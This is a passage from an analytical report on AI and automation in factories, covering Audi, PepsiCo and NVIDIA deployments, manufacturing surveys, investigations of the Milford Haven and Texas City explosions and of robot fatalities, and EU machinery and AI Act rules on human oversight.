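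Weld spatter is metal that splashes during welding and sticks to the car body, where it can later break a cable. Workers at Audi's plant in Neckarsulm, Germany, used to search the underbody for spatter and remove it by hand. Audi's *Artificial intelligence*, a press release from May 2025, describes a camera system that took over the search, marking each spot with light. Audi reported that by January 2026 a robot arm was also grinding off the spatter in place of workers.

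In less than a year, the worker's role went roughly from acting on the system's advice to handling exceptions. A worker holding a grinder would notice if the light shone on clean metal, and might notice a splash that the cameras had missed. The robot presumably grinds wherever the system directs it. Grinding is hard physical work, which is a good reason to give it to a robot, but Audi gave no error rate in either announcement and did not say who checks the result.

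Other cameras, at Ingolstadt and Neckarsulm, check that each technical label has the right content and language and is in the right place. Employees still make spot checks, which catch frequent errors much sooner than rare ones. For example, if employees check every fiftieth car and a software update makes the cameras accept the wrong language on every car, an employee will find the error within 50 cars. But if the cameras pass one bad label in every 1,000 cars, the spot checks will find an average of one bad label per 50,000 cars, or about one every 167 shifts at 300 cars a shift.

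Neckarsulm also uses AI to check spot welds. According to an older Audi account, the plant makes about 1.5 million welds on 300 cars each shift, or 5,000 per car. Staff used to test a random selection with ultrasound and can now concentrate on the welds that look abnormal. If the software flagged one weld in 1,000, staff would have 1,500 to examine each shift, which would take 25 hours at a minute each. The threshold for flagging a weld therefore has to depend partly on how many people are available. Random tests are still useful because a plant that only tests flagged welds can't measure how many bad ones the software passes.

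In the paint shop, a program called ProcessGuardAIn monitors machine and sensor data and alerts experts when something looks abnormal. Audi was piloting it in January 2026 and planned to put it into regular use in the second quarter. For now, the experts work out what is wrong. In later versions, Audi wants an app to guide employees through the solution step by step. This should make repairs faster, but it would take away practice in diagnosis, a skill Bainbridge thought operators would need most when the instructions did not cover the problem.

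### Moving a line's control onto local servers

Audi's Edge Cloud 4 Production is a group of servers inside the plant that does the work of many separate industrial computers. Audi began testing it in July 2022 at Böllinger Höfe, a small-series plant, and a year later the servers took over part of the guidance for assembly workers, according to Audi's *Edge Cloud 4 Production*. Audi then introduced virtual PLCs (another name for software PLCs) in the body shop for a Lamborghini model. By January 2026 they were also running in the body shop for the A5 and A6 at Neckarsulm, where about 100 robots help make several hundred car bodies a day.

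Moving to virtual PLCs changes where the software makes decisions but not how it makes them, because a virtual PLC is not a learned controller. The move matters for oversight because learned software is going onto the same platform. Audi also intends to run the weld-spatter system there, so it has to show that control programs stay reliable on a shared server.

TÜV, a German testing organisation, has certified Audi's virtual PLCs, which include a safety function from Siemens (Audi calls this a world first in manufacturing). So a plant can run some safety functions on a server if they are certified. Audi's *Edge Cloud 4 Production* describes a laboratory test in which the head of Audi's Production Lab unplugged one server while two others went on controlling 36 production cycles.

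The test shows that the system can survive the loss of a machine, but a faulty update can reach every server. Audi has removed more than 1,000 industrial PCs from its German assembly lines, and a fault in one of those would typically have affected one station. Sven Müller, who manages the project, says in Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Human-centric digitalisation* that hardware changes took months or years during the Covid pandemic, whereas Audi can now deploy production software in minutes or hours. Faster deployment lets Audi make repairs sooner, but it also means that faulty updates can reach production sooner.

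Müller also says that workers see the same screen as before. They don't have to learn a new one, but they also can't tell from the screen that the system behind it has changed. His team shows operators early mock-ups and finds out which buttons they use. This is a sensible way to design for normal running, but the buttons operators rarely use may be the ones they need when the line fails.

### A twin for redesigning a plant

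PepsiCo uses digital twins to try out changes to factories and warehouses before making them. The twins reproduce machines, conveyors, pallet routes and operators' walking paths, and AI agents use them to test and refine changes. People then decide what to build. Used this way, the software is closer to a digital shadow than to a twin in the strict sense, because people carry out the changes. They have days or weeks to look for mistakes first.

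Siemens (2026), which sells the software, reported a 20% increase in throughput "on initial deployment". In a later blog post, Siemens wrote that the increase occurred at one Gatorade plant in the United States within three months. PepsiCo, the buyer, gives the same figure for its pilot locations in New Food's *PepsiCo partners with Siemens and NVIDIA to roll out AI digital twins*. But Siemens does not explain what the plant changed or which months it compared. Suppose a plant's filling machine can handle 1,200 bottles a minute and its packing machine only 1,000. Replacing the packing machine with one that matches the filling machine would raise throughput by 20%, whether engineers had found the bottleneck with a digital twin or by timing the machines.

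The other figures are less well supported. Siemens's press release presents a 10 to 15% cut in capital spending as a result, while the blog post calls it an estimate. According to the press release, the twin also identified "up to 90 percent" of potential problems before any physical change. Calculating that share requires counting the problems the twin missed, which only appear after the plant has made the change and run for a while.

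Simulation can also produce more options than anyone can review. A manager at Gestamp, which makes car parts, told Automotive Manufacturing Solutions that the company had run 75 million scenarios in a week and a half, or more than 80 a second. People can check the assumptions behind such a comparison and study the few scenarios that score highest. Those scenarios will tend to look better than they are, because choosing the highest scores favours scenarios that the simulation overrates.

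### Agents that investigate production problems

In June 2026, the chip company NVIDIA announced a design for a "factory manager agent", a program that uses a large language model to give work to more specialised programs. In an example NVIDIA (2026) published in November, a camera on a circuit-board line reports a suspect board. One program inspects the board again, another arranges for a robot to take it for rework, and a third looks for the cause. The result is a report with evidence and a recommended correction.

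NVIDIA leaves developers to define which decisions an operator must review, so a developer sets the operator's authority over the agent in advance, possibly without having worked on the line. Sending a good board to rework wastes only a few minutes, but if the report lists solder paste as the cause of a defect when the real cause is a worn nozzle, the plant may change its paste and go on making bad boards for days. An engineer who reads a tidy report may not look much further, much as people inspecting chocolate bars searched less of the mould once a box marked one bar.

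According to NVIDIA's June announcement, the Taiwanese manufacturers Foxconn, Pegatron, Wistron and Advantech were the first to use the design. The gains NVIDIA listed for them were nearly all forecasts. Foxconn projects that finding the cause of a fault will take 80% less time. Pegatron estimates that it will save 15% on duplicate equipment, because using its robots better would let it do without expensive standby machines. If that works, the plant will also have less to fall back on when the agent fails. Advantech's agent already acts autonomously in its factories, but it manages only the lighting, heating and air conditioning.

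One supplier reported measured results for an inspection agent built for Cooler Master, a maker of computer parts. The agent detected 99.6% of defects and let 78% fewer through than before. If both figures refer to the same inspection, the old method already caught about 98.2%. The 99.6% is hard to judge because the announcement gives no false alarm rate, and a program that rejected every part would catch 100% of defects.

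Agents are also starting to write the programs that control equipment. On 3 December 2026, Rockwell Automation (2026) demonstrated one that writes PLC programs on a computer beside the line, with no connection to the cloud. Separate software controls which files, networks and systems the agent can reach, so the agent cannot easily give itself more access. These limits protect the plant from an agent that acts outside its task, but not from a bad program that an engineer approves and installs. Ryan Treece, who sells industrial data systems, told Automotive Manufacturing Solutions that factories now need people who know the process and can also troubleshoot code, "especially when AI generates bad code".

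### What managers tell surveys

Examples from individual plants cannot show how common any of this is. The OECD's *AI in manufacturing* describes adoption in the European Union's factories as modest and highly fragmented. More detailed figures come mainly from trade groups, consultancies and sellers. Manufacturers Alliance's *The Great Acceleration* (2026) combines a survey of 100 manufacturing leaders with almost 40 interviews. The *Survey* (2026) by the Manufacturing Leadership Council, a US industry association, does not give the number of respondents. MIT Technology Review Insights' *Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (2026), sponsored by the software company AVEVA, cites another of the Council's surveys. Industrial Equipment News reports on a survey by Tata Consultancy Services and Amazon's cloud business, which both sell such systems. The consultancy Grant Thornton asked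 about controls as well as adoption for its *Manufacturing insights* (2026).

| Survey | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers Alliance | Use of AI agents in operations | 6% in live production, 32% in pilots, 39% looking for uses |
| MIT Technology Review Insights | Use of AI agents, now or planned | 66% |
| MIT Technology Review Insights | Expecting some factory autonomy by 2030 | 40% |
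| Manufacturing Leadership Council | Agreement that "tomorrow's factory" will manage itself and learn by itself | 79%, most of them only partly |
| Industrial Equipment News | Expecting agents to manage 11 to 50% of routine production decisions by 2028 | 74% |
| Grant Thornton | Having a tested plan for AI incidents | 7% |

The gap between the 6% and the 66% is smaller than it looks, because Manufacturers Alliance's 6% rises to 77% when pilots and companies still looking for uses are added. The same factories can therefore be described as barely using agents or as rushing towards them. With 100 respondents, the true share with agents in live production could be anywhere from about 2% to 13%, even if the sample represents manufacturers well.

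The bigger numbers are mostly about the future, and none of the results in the table gives the share of plants that let software act without a person's approval. None of the 20 questions published by the Manufacturing Leadership Council covers this either. The best indication may be a remark by Rob McGreevy, AVEVA's chief product officer, who expects AI to work mostly in an advisory role for the foreseeable future, with full autonomy limited to narrow, highly repetitive tasks. This is more persuasive than a forecast of rapid change would be, because McGreevy's company sells the software.

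Managers mostly blame data when projects stall. In Manufacturers Alliance's survey, 63% said their data needed cleaning and mapping before a pilot could start, and only 3% said it needed no cleaning. Belden, which makes cables and network equipment, is developing an AI tool at its plant in Richmond, Indiana. Its head of digitalisation does not expect to copy the tool to sites that have different data, business software and procedures for handling defects. In *Industry 4.0 Barometer 2026*, Unger, Hitzegrad and colleagues (2026) also blame isolated data and rigid structures for Europe's slow progress, though most of them work for a consultancy that sells help with both.

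In the Council's survey, old equipment was the most common obstacle, and the share of respondents naming data that different systems cannot exchange rose from 22% to 37% in a year. The shares naming several other obstacles, including a culture that resists change and difficulty in moving from pilot to full use, fell by at least seven percentage points. The design of the question may explain some of that fall. Respondents could choose only three obstacles, and the 2026 list had a new one, so some who chose data or the new obstacle may have left out culture even though it was still a problem.

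### Workers' jobs, mostly as other people describe them

Companies now report much less resistance to AI from employees. In 2024, 66% told Manufacturers Alliance that "intrinsic resistance to AI taking over" was a major obstacle, and in 2026, 10% cited employee resistance. The wording changed between the two surveys, and managers answered both. Employees may well have become more comfortable with the tools, as the Alliance concludes. They may also have stopped telling managers about their objections, or the AI they have encountered so far may not have taken over anything they cared about.

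Some workers have a good deal of control over the software. Toyota gave all its factory employees a platform for making AI models, for instance to inspect adhesive or spot trouble in an injection moulding machine, and by 2024 they had made more than 10,000. Someone who has trained a model for their own machine has a fair idea of which conditions its training data left out, but the next person to work there may not. Managers of a plant with thousands of such models also need to know who looks after each one.

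The effect on the pace of work is harder to determine. Audi reports that its label cameras save about a minute of production time per car. If that is a worker's minute, the saving is five hours over a shift of 300 cars. Audi does not say whether workers get those hours as slack or extra tasks, or whether the plant employs fewer people. In a sponsored article, AVEVA says that people who once specialised in one line or one maintenance task can now take on several. Workers may see this as more machines to watch, even if their managers see it as a more varied job.

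Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues spent two years holding workshops and interviews with manufacturers and technology suppliers in the car, aerospace and coatings industries. In *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling* (2025), they warn that inspectors may come to depend on AI, gradually lose the ability to question its decisions or diagnose a problem, and become "mere assistants" to the system. It is a position paper, and it does not report how many participants raised the problem or whether any plant had measured it. As evidence for the loss of knowledge, Oppermann and colleagues cite a case study of an accounting firm. They recommend that plants show every human correction on a timeline beside the system's alerts, so that it would be clear if people were correcting the system less over time.

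Cameras and sensors that monitor a product can also monitor the person making it. The supplier DeepHow is developing an agent for Foxconn that tracks workers' movements as they assemble circuit boards and helps them follow the standard procedure. NVIDIA credits the agent with helping to raise the share of boards that are right the first time by 3%. NVIDIA does not mention whether supervisors can see an individual's record, or whether workers had any say in that. In such a record, an assembler who departs from the procedure because a part fits badly could look the same as one who is careless.

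Data can also help workers make their case to managers. Sam Batey, head of AI at Foxtrot, told Manufacturers Alliance about shop-floor staff who were frustrated that management did not appreciate something they knew about the process. With AI, they could use readings to back up a hunch about a temperature.

### When approval becomes routine

Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model* argues that human approval of AI recommendations can become a formality. It describes an AI system that reviews production plans overnight and has a long queue of recommendations ready by morning, each waiting for a person's approval. After accepting hundreds of accurate recommendations, employees may stop examining them closely. Limited time makes this likely, since reviewing 300 recommendations would take ten hours at two minutes each, or two and a half hours at 30 seconds each.

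The article draws on interviews with companies that sell software, not with the employees who approve its recommendations. The companies' proposed remedy is to let software make routine decisions within set limits and to send people only unusual or serious ones. This is reasonable, but it would also help the companies sell more autonomous software. Rich Campagna of the security company Palo Alto Networks says customers usually start by having a person validate each recommendation. After seeing enough good ones, they may stop requiring approval for that type of decision.

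A high acceptance rate supports removing the human reviewer only if reviewers actually check the recommendations. Suppose that ten out of 500 recommendations are wrong. An attentive employee rejects those ten, giving the software an acceptance rate of 98%, while an employee who clicks "accept" every time gives it 100%. Careless review therefore makes the software look more ready to run without a reviewer. A plant could test whether its reviewers are paying attention by adding a few recommendations it knows are wrong to the queue, just as it might put marked defective boards onto a line.

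Some operators keep paying attention. Those at Yokkaichi phoned because the AI's valve movements worried them. But they had controlled the column by hand until shortly before and had only one controller to watch, advantages that an employee with 300 recommendations from a dozen programs does not have.

### Why the accounts lean towards success

Managers, sellers and researchers all want to keep experienced workers' knowledge in the plant. Charter Manufacturing, for example, told Manufacturers Alliance that it prefers to train existing staff because they know its processes well. They disagree more about jobs. One manufacturer told the Alliance that it was moving people to more valuable work and not laying anyone off, while respondents to an industrial AI survey by the Manufacturing Leadership Council expected to cut staff. Both accounts can be true if companies shrink by not replacing people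 who leave. In the Alliance's survey, 78% of companies offered training to deal with AI's effects on their workforce, but only 21% offered job rotation, redeployment or support for displaced workers.

Companies rarely publicize failures. Suppose that 100 plants install a digital twin that makes no difference, and that a plant's throughput over three months varies for other reasons with a standard deviation of 10%. Throughput would still rise by 20% or more at two or three plants, and those are the results companies would be most likely to announce. PepsiCo's digital twin may have caused its gain, but one plant's result, published because it was good, cannot rule out luck.

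People also measure autonomy in different ways. On the imaginary extruder, the learned controller makes 28,800 decisions in a shift, and the operator might make 20, about material, stoppages and quality. Software therefore makes 99.9% of the individual decisions. But if a manager lists five kinds of decision and the software handles one of them, its share is 20%. Only the second figure falls within the 11 to 50% that most respondents to the Tata and Amazon survey expected by 2028.

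Companies can make their accounts more believable by announcing a test before they know the result. In January 2026, Audi was connecting an AI model to the controllers for temperature and air volume in a paint dryer, and said it would measure the energy saving until the summer. Anyone can now ask for the figure, good or bad. A plant could likewise announce that it will measure how often operators override a new system and how often they turn out to be right.

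## What accident and incident records show

After a fatal explosion, government investigators collect the control system's records and question the operators. Their reports are the fullest public accounts of what people supervising automation could see and how long they had to act. Unlike announcements of higher throughput, these reports don't depend on a company's decision to publicize its results. Because investigators only study plants where something went badly wrong, their reports can show how supervision fails but not how often.

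### Milford Haven: 275 alarms in eleven minutes

On 24 July 1994, lightning disrupted operations at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The operators kept part of the plant running, and pumps kept sending flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet was closed. About five hours after the storm, the liquid escaped downstream and exploded, injuring 26 people.

*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the British safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, lists a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open, screens that gave no overview of the process, and so many alarms that operators responded less effectively. The regulator's full investigation counted 275 alarms for two operators in the last eleven minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. If the two had shared them equally, each would have had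 4.8 seconds per alarm. That is about as long as the inspectors at Siemens took to judge one photograph of a circuit board, and it would have left the operators no time to act on an alarm after judging it.

The earlier calculation about false alarms treated the detectors as independent, so it does not cover this case. In an alarm flood like the one at Milford Haven, most alarms may be true, but they are triggered by the consequences of one fault, and the operator has to work back to the cause. Here the cause was itself unlikely to raise an alarm, because the system recorded the valve as open. A single screen comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out of it would have helped the operators more than additional accurate alarms.

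The operators did have time earlier. The Health and Safety Executive also criticises attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The plant was the kind Bainbridge considered difficult, one that is expensive to stop and slow to fail.

### Texas City: a level that fell on the screen and rose in the tower

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes the refinery explosion that killed 15 people and injured 180 on 23 March 2005. Operators were restarting a 52-metre distillation tower after a month of maintenance. Instructions about where to send the product got confused, and the operator at the control board closed the valve that drained the bottom of the tower. Liquid then flowed in for more than three hours with none coming out.

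The level gauge covered only the lowest 2.7 metres or so, and it was wrongly calibrated:

| Time | Gauge reading | Level the reading implied | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night shift, after filling | 99% | 2.7 m | 4 m |
| 11:16 | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The operator expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up, so the false reading looked right.

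Several other things should have exposed the error. An alarm set at 72% was on the whole time, but it had gone off 65 times in the last 19 startups and operators expected it. A second, separately wired switch should have sounded at 78% and never did. Nobody knew its trip point, so nobody noticed that it had failed, and the operator took its silence as confirmation that the level had come down. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to read for years. No automatic device stopped the flow when the tower was too full.

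A device shut down the furnace if too little liquid reached it. Operators knew that a low level in the tower could damage equipment and stop the startup, so they habitually overfilled it. An interlock that protects against one unsafe condition can lead people to risk the opposite one if nothing protects against that too.

#### What a pencil would have shown

The information needed to catch the mistake was in the control room. Feed was entering at about 20,000 barrels a day, or 132,500 litres an hour. The tower held 586,100 litres over its 52 metres, which is about 11,300 litres a metre. With the outlet shut, the level should therefore have risen by

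132,500 / 11,300 ≈ 11.7 metres an hour

Starting from 4 metres at 9:51, that gives 20.6 metres at 11:16, very close to the level that investigators later worked out.

The operator did not know about the extra liquid from the night shift, and a faulty flow meter showed about 4,100 barrels a day leaving. Even with both errors, the same calculation gives a level of nearly 16 metres at 11:16, when the gauge implied 2.6 metres, a difference large enough for even a rough estimate to be useful. But the startup procedure did not include the calculation, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the display gave too little information about the imbalance between the flows. A single operator was also running two other process units from the same board.

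Any plant with a digital twin can easily run this check. It compares what went in with what came out, so it does not rely on the gauge that feeds the twin.

#### Three hours, then less than two minutes

At 12:41 the pressure in the tower rose, and the crew attributed it to overheating, which had happened in earlier startups. They vented some of the pressure and cut the heat. The operator, worried that nothing was leaving the tower, also began opening the drain valve. This was the right action, but it came too late and briefly made things worse, because the hot liquid leaving the bottom passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed. The contents of the tower expanded and began to boil, so the level at the top kept rising even after the total amount of liquid had started to fall.

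At 13:14 liquid spilled over the top and opened the relief valves, which sent it to a drum with a tall open stack. A little over four minutes later it was spraying from the stack. Someone reported this by radio, and about 15 seconds later the operators started shutting off fuel to the furnace. The vapour ignited at 13:20:04, less than two minutes after liquid reached the top of the stack. The drum's high-level alarm registered in that same second, along with hundreds of others.

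People trusted an instrument too much, but the automation was not the weak part of this loop. The written procedure called for the drain valve to be in automatic mode to hold the gauge reading at 50%. The gauge was wrong all morning, but it never read below 78%, so an ordinary level controller would have kept opening the valve. Operators used manual mode because the level swung badly during startups and nobody had fixed the loop.

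The U.S. Chemical Safety Board lays much of the blame on management. Operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row, the training department had shrunk from 28 people to eight, and there were no simulators for practising startups. Because there were so many causes, we cannot tell from the investigation whether a better screen alone would have prevented the explosion. A working high-level cut-off on the feed probably would have prevented it, because it wouldn't have depended on anybody noticing the high level.

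### People inside the machine's reach

Explosions are a hazard of process plants, but on a production line a person is more likely to die because a machine moves while they are inside it. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 robot-related deaths in the national register of fatal injuries at work. In 32 of them, the robot struck or caught the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 happened during maintenance. The record describes the task for 17 of those 24, and in 12 it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or finding a fault.

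Software that handles the routine work leaves the small interruptions to people. For example, a robot that stacks straight boxes by itself needs a person to deal with a crooked one. Under supervision by exception, much of the remaining human work therefore takes place inside the machine, just after something has gone wrong.

The Machine Record's *Employee Is Caught And Killed In Dairy Palletizer Equipment*, an entry in a private registry of accidents, describes a worker killed at an American dairy in 2020 while trying to clear a jam, or to reposition a gate or sensor, in a machine that stacks crates on pallets. An interlock would have stopped the machine if the worker had opened the safety gate, but he went through a gap beside it, and a panel returning to its starting position crushed him. *Employee Is Killed When Crushed By Palletizer Machine*, from the same registry, describes an operator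 who died at a cheese plant at 3:50 in the morning in February 2024, possibly after going in to straighten a box. Neither account gives the time the person had to get clear, but in such a confined space it can only have been moments.

*작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* (설, 2026), a report for the news site iNews24, describes a fatal accident on 21 September 2026 at a food factory in Goseong, South Korea, belonging to an affiliate of Ottogi. The palletising robot developed a problem during a test of stacking goods for export. Staff stopped it, dealt with the problem and told everyone to leave. A contractor's employee in his forties was still inside, tidying products on a pallet, when someone who had not seen him restarted the robot. He died four days later. Police and the labour ministry are investigating, so it is too early to say who was at fault.

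On this account, the check that the area was empty failed at Goseong. Telling people to leave works only if everyone hears and someone looks carefully. Layne recommends a complete power shutdown with lockout, in which each person who enters fixes a padlock to the power switch and keeps the key. Whoever restarts the machine can then check for remaining padlocks without having to see into it.

Stopping a robot quickly would not always be enough. In 1979, in the first known death caused by a robot in the United States, an arm that retrieved parts struck a man and carried on working normally. Its behaviour gave no sign that anything had happened, and nobody found him for half an hour.

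### When someone falsifies the picture

The instruments and screens in the accidents above were misleading by mistake, but attackers can also deceive operators deliberately. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant while operators saw normal readings, so watching the screen more closely could not have helped them. In 2017, attackers reached the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Its operators could no longer be sure that the plant would shut itself down if everything else failed, which is harder to notice than the loss of a reading.

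### How many accidents there are depends on who has to report them

Published counts of robot accidents differ enormously, mainly because each record has its own threshold:

| Record | What puts a case in it | Cases | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US deaths, 1992–2017 | A death at work | 41 | 1.6 |
| US severe injury reports, 2015–2022 | An injury serious enough that the employer must report it | 77 | 10 |
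| South Korea, 2009–2019 | An injury to an operator | 369 | 34 |
| Ohio, 2001–2020 | A claim for compensation | 1,076 | 54 |

The second row comes from *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024). Of its 77 accidents, 54 involved stationary robots and 23 involved mobile ones. The Korean figures are from *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, and the Ohio figures are from *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026). The Ohio data cover only one state but include every claim, and they contain more than five times as many cases a year as the severe injury reports.

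Even robot-related deaths are hard to count. EHS Today reported that researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health had identified at least 61 between 1992 and 2015. Layne, at the same institute, later found 41 over a period two years longer. There is no agreed definition of a robot, and the injury codes had no separate entry for one. Layne therefore searched the written descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each case. Layne thinks the count of 41 is probably too low.

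Trends are also hard to interpret, because officials wrote fuller accounts over time. Maintenance appears in 42% of the deaths up to 2004 and 73% of the later ones, but the share of descriptions that name the type of robot also rose, from 53% to 91%, over the same periods. The fuller accounts could explain much of the increase in deaths linked to maintenance.

In Ohio, claims fell by about half over the twenty years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards and technology may have contributed. The fall is encouraging, but the count is not adjusted for changes in the number of robots or of people working near them. Many of the claims also have little to do with control; about a fifth were for overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts.

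### Why nobody can count the accidents involving AI

These counts do not show whether learned software is making factories safer or more dangerous. The newest ends in 2022. For 2025 and 2026 there are individual reports like the one from Goseong, which does not specify what kind of software drove the robot. The records could miss much of the harm caused by learned controllers and AI agents in factories, so they do not establish that this harm has been small.

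One reason is that the records contain little detail. Each Ohio claim includes a description of one to three sentences. Three reviewers read 2,399 of these descriptions and found 1,076 that involved a robot. In 55% of those, they could not tell whether the robot was in a cage, and in 33% they could not tell whether it was switched on. Descriptions that often omit whether the robot was on are unlikely to record that a neural network chose its speed.

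The other reason is that these records start with an injury. A near miss need not appear in any of them, nor need a learned controller that ruins a night's production or stops a line for a day. Before the explosion at Texas City, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range in most of the tower's startups over five years, and in two startups since the beginning of 2003 the pressure had exceeded the relief valves' settings. The same stack had also had eight serious releases in earlier years. The company investigated none of this, although its own computers held the startup data, and outsiders learned of it because the explosion killed people.

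Accident records can omit most of a learned controller's serious mistakes. Suppose learned controllers in one country make 1,000 serious mistakes a year, and interlocks, alert operators and luck prevent injury in 990 of them. The other ten cause injuries that are recorded. If one description in five mentions the software, a researcher searching for AI accidents will find two. The same search would find two if the controllers had made only ten mistakes and each had injured someone. Liveline's statement that it has had no safety incidents attributed to its learned controllers is useful but has the same limitation, because an incident is attributed to the controller only if someone suspects it.

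### From conventional automation to learned control

A padlock on the power switch protects a worker from a robot run by a learned system as well as from a conventional one. Most of the lessons about instruments also apply to both. Either kind of controller can act on a false level reading or set off a flood of alarms. An AI system that grouped 275 alarms by their likely cause might help, provided it did not also rely on the false indication that the shut valve was open.

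People who work beside a conventional palletiser for years learn its cycle and may judge, sometimes fatally, that they have time to reach in. That judgement becomes less reliable if a learned robot varies its path from one box to the next. But a learned robot that jammed half as often would also halve the number of times anyone has to go inside, so it could either increase or reduce deaths overall. The 41 American deaths don't show which effect is larger, because most appear to have involved traditional industrial robots.

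A controller that learns from past operation can learn operators' unsafe habits, a danger that a written control rule doesn't have. In 15 of the 19 startups at Texas City, including the last, the tower filled beyond the range of its gauge. A controller trained to match the operators in those records would have learned to overfill the tower, with no example of the consequences until the nineteenth startup. Liveline's penalty for departing from operators' setpoints carries the same risk.

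Startups are also rare in the data. Nineteen in five years is about one every 96 days, so if each lasted a day they would supply roughly 1% of the training records. Amoco, which owned the refinery before BP, had found from 15 years of operations that incidents were ten times as likely during startups as in normal running. If that ratio holds per day, nearly a tenth of the incidents would fall within that 1% of the records. Both of the learned systems in daily use described earlier have run mainly during steady production, so their track records give little evidence of how such a controller would handle a cold, half-full tower.

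Accidents involving a learned controller would also be harder to investigate. At Texas City, investigators could compare the operator's actions with a written procedure, test the instruments and calculate the true level from the flows. With a learned controller, there might be no written rule, so they would need the exact model that was running and the data it received. The Texas City investigation took two years. At Liveline's average of about four weeks per version, a controller would be replaced about 26 times in that period, and the version running during the accident would survive only if the plant had kept a copy.

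## What laws, standards and official guidance require of people and machines

From 20 January 2027, European law will require some new machines to keep some of the evidence an accident investigator would need. If a machine's safety software can change its own behaviour, the machine must record data on its safety decisions and keep the data for a year. A log of the versions of any safety software must stay available for five years after each upload. The Texas City investigation took two years, so its investigators would have had to secure the decision data early. A learned controller that only adjusts an extruder's screw speed needs neither record, because it performs no safety function.

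Laws, standards and guidance differ in legal force. The EU's machinery law binds manufacturers, and American workplace rules bind employers. Technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory, although a European manufacturer's machine is legally presumed to comply if the manufacturer follows an officially listed ("harmonised") standard. Guidance from government agencies is only advice. All of these show what regulators and engineers accept, but they are weaker evidence of what works, since a law can require people to oversee a machine effectively even if nobody has shown that they can.

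### New machines in Europe

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. It applies from 20 January 2027, corrected from the 14 January in the printed text, according to the machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions. The Regulation covers machines new to the EU market, including those a company builds for its own use.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation mostly does not affect existing production lines. Under its consolidated text, a plant takes on a manufacturer's duties if it makes a "substantial modification". This is a change that the original manufacturer did not foresee and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new protective equipment that alters the safety control system or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. A plant that adds a learned controller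 to its extruder and leaves the interlocks as they are probably stays outside this definition, however often it replaces the controller. If a robot's learned paths extend past the old fence and the plant has to wire a new gate into the safety circuit, the plant probably becomes a manufacturer.

Most manufacturers may assess their own machines, but six categories always need an independent assessor, known as a notified body. Two of these concern learning. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The other covers machines with such a system built in, although the assessor then examines only that system. Legislators justified this requirement by citing the systems' dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connections to other equipment. They exempted software that cannot learn or evolve.

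The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a neural network that learned before delivery and no longer changes. Such a network may be exempt because its behaviour does not evolve in the factory. But the exemption describes software "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", and the network learned its behaviour rather than being programmed with it.

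A machine whose behaviour evolves must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space" and must be correctable at all times. A palletising robot could learn a quicker route between two pallets, but not one that leaves its cell. On any machine, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in a risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. This would prevent the learned controller from changing the extruder's 260 °C trip point.

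Several of the general requirements address problems that appeared in the accidents and experiments:

| Requirement for the machine's design | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Avoid monitoring that needs lengthy concentration | People lose attention within about half an hour when little happens |
| Do not overload the operator with information | 275 alarms in eleven minutes at Milford Haven |
| Let the operator check at any time that warning devices work | The high-level switch at Texas City that had failed without anyone noticing |
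| Let the operator confirm that the danger zone is empty, or block starting while someone is inside; failing both, give a warning and time to leave | The restart at Goseong |
| Keep protective devices working, or stop the machine, if power or the network fails | Control that depends on a distant computer |

The requirement on concentration is a principle that designers must take into account, not an absolute ban. It was already in the 2006 directive, so European law reflected Bainbridge's point about attention long before learned controllers reached factories. The requirement also counts against relying on override as the main safeguard. Under the Regulation, the emergency stop is likewise a backup to other safeguards and cannot replace them.

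Under a newer principle, machines with evolving behaviour should, where relevant, communicate to operators what they are about to do and why. The operators at Yokkaichi who phoned about the valve movements might have welcomed such explanations.

### Machinery moves out of the AI Act's direct rules

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on makers of "high-risk" systems. AI in a product is high-risk if the product needs independent assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. An annex to the Act lists product laws in two sections. The high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by Section A, but nearly all of those duties apply to Section B products only if the product's own law imposes them.

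The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery from Section A to Section B in July 2026. The European Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, a law that the Commission writes and that Parliament or the member states' Council can block. The requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. They must reflect the Act's rules on risk management, data quality, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy and security. They must also cover the manufacturer's quality system, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

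The list omits Article 26, which sets duties for organisations that use high-risk AI. An employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and tell workers before introducing such a system. The transfer therefore covers how a manufacturer builds a machine, but not whom the factory puts in charge of it. Other employment law partly covers these duties. The Machinery Regulation lets member states set their own rules to protect people who use machines, and EU directives on workplace safety already require employers to inform, train and consult workers.

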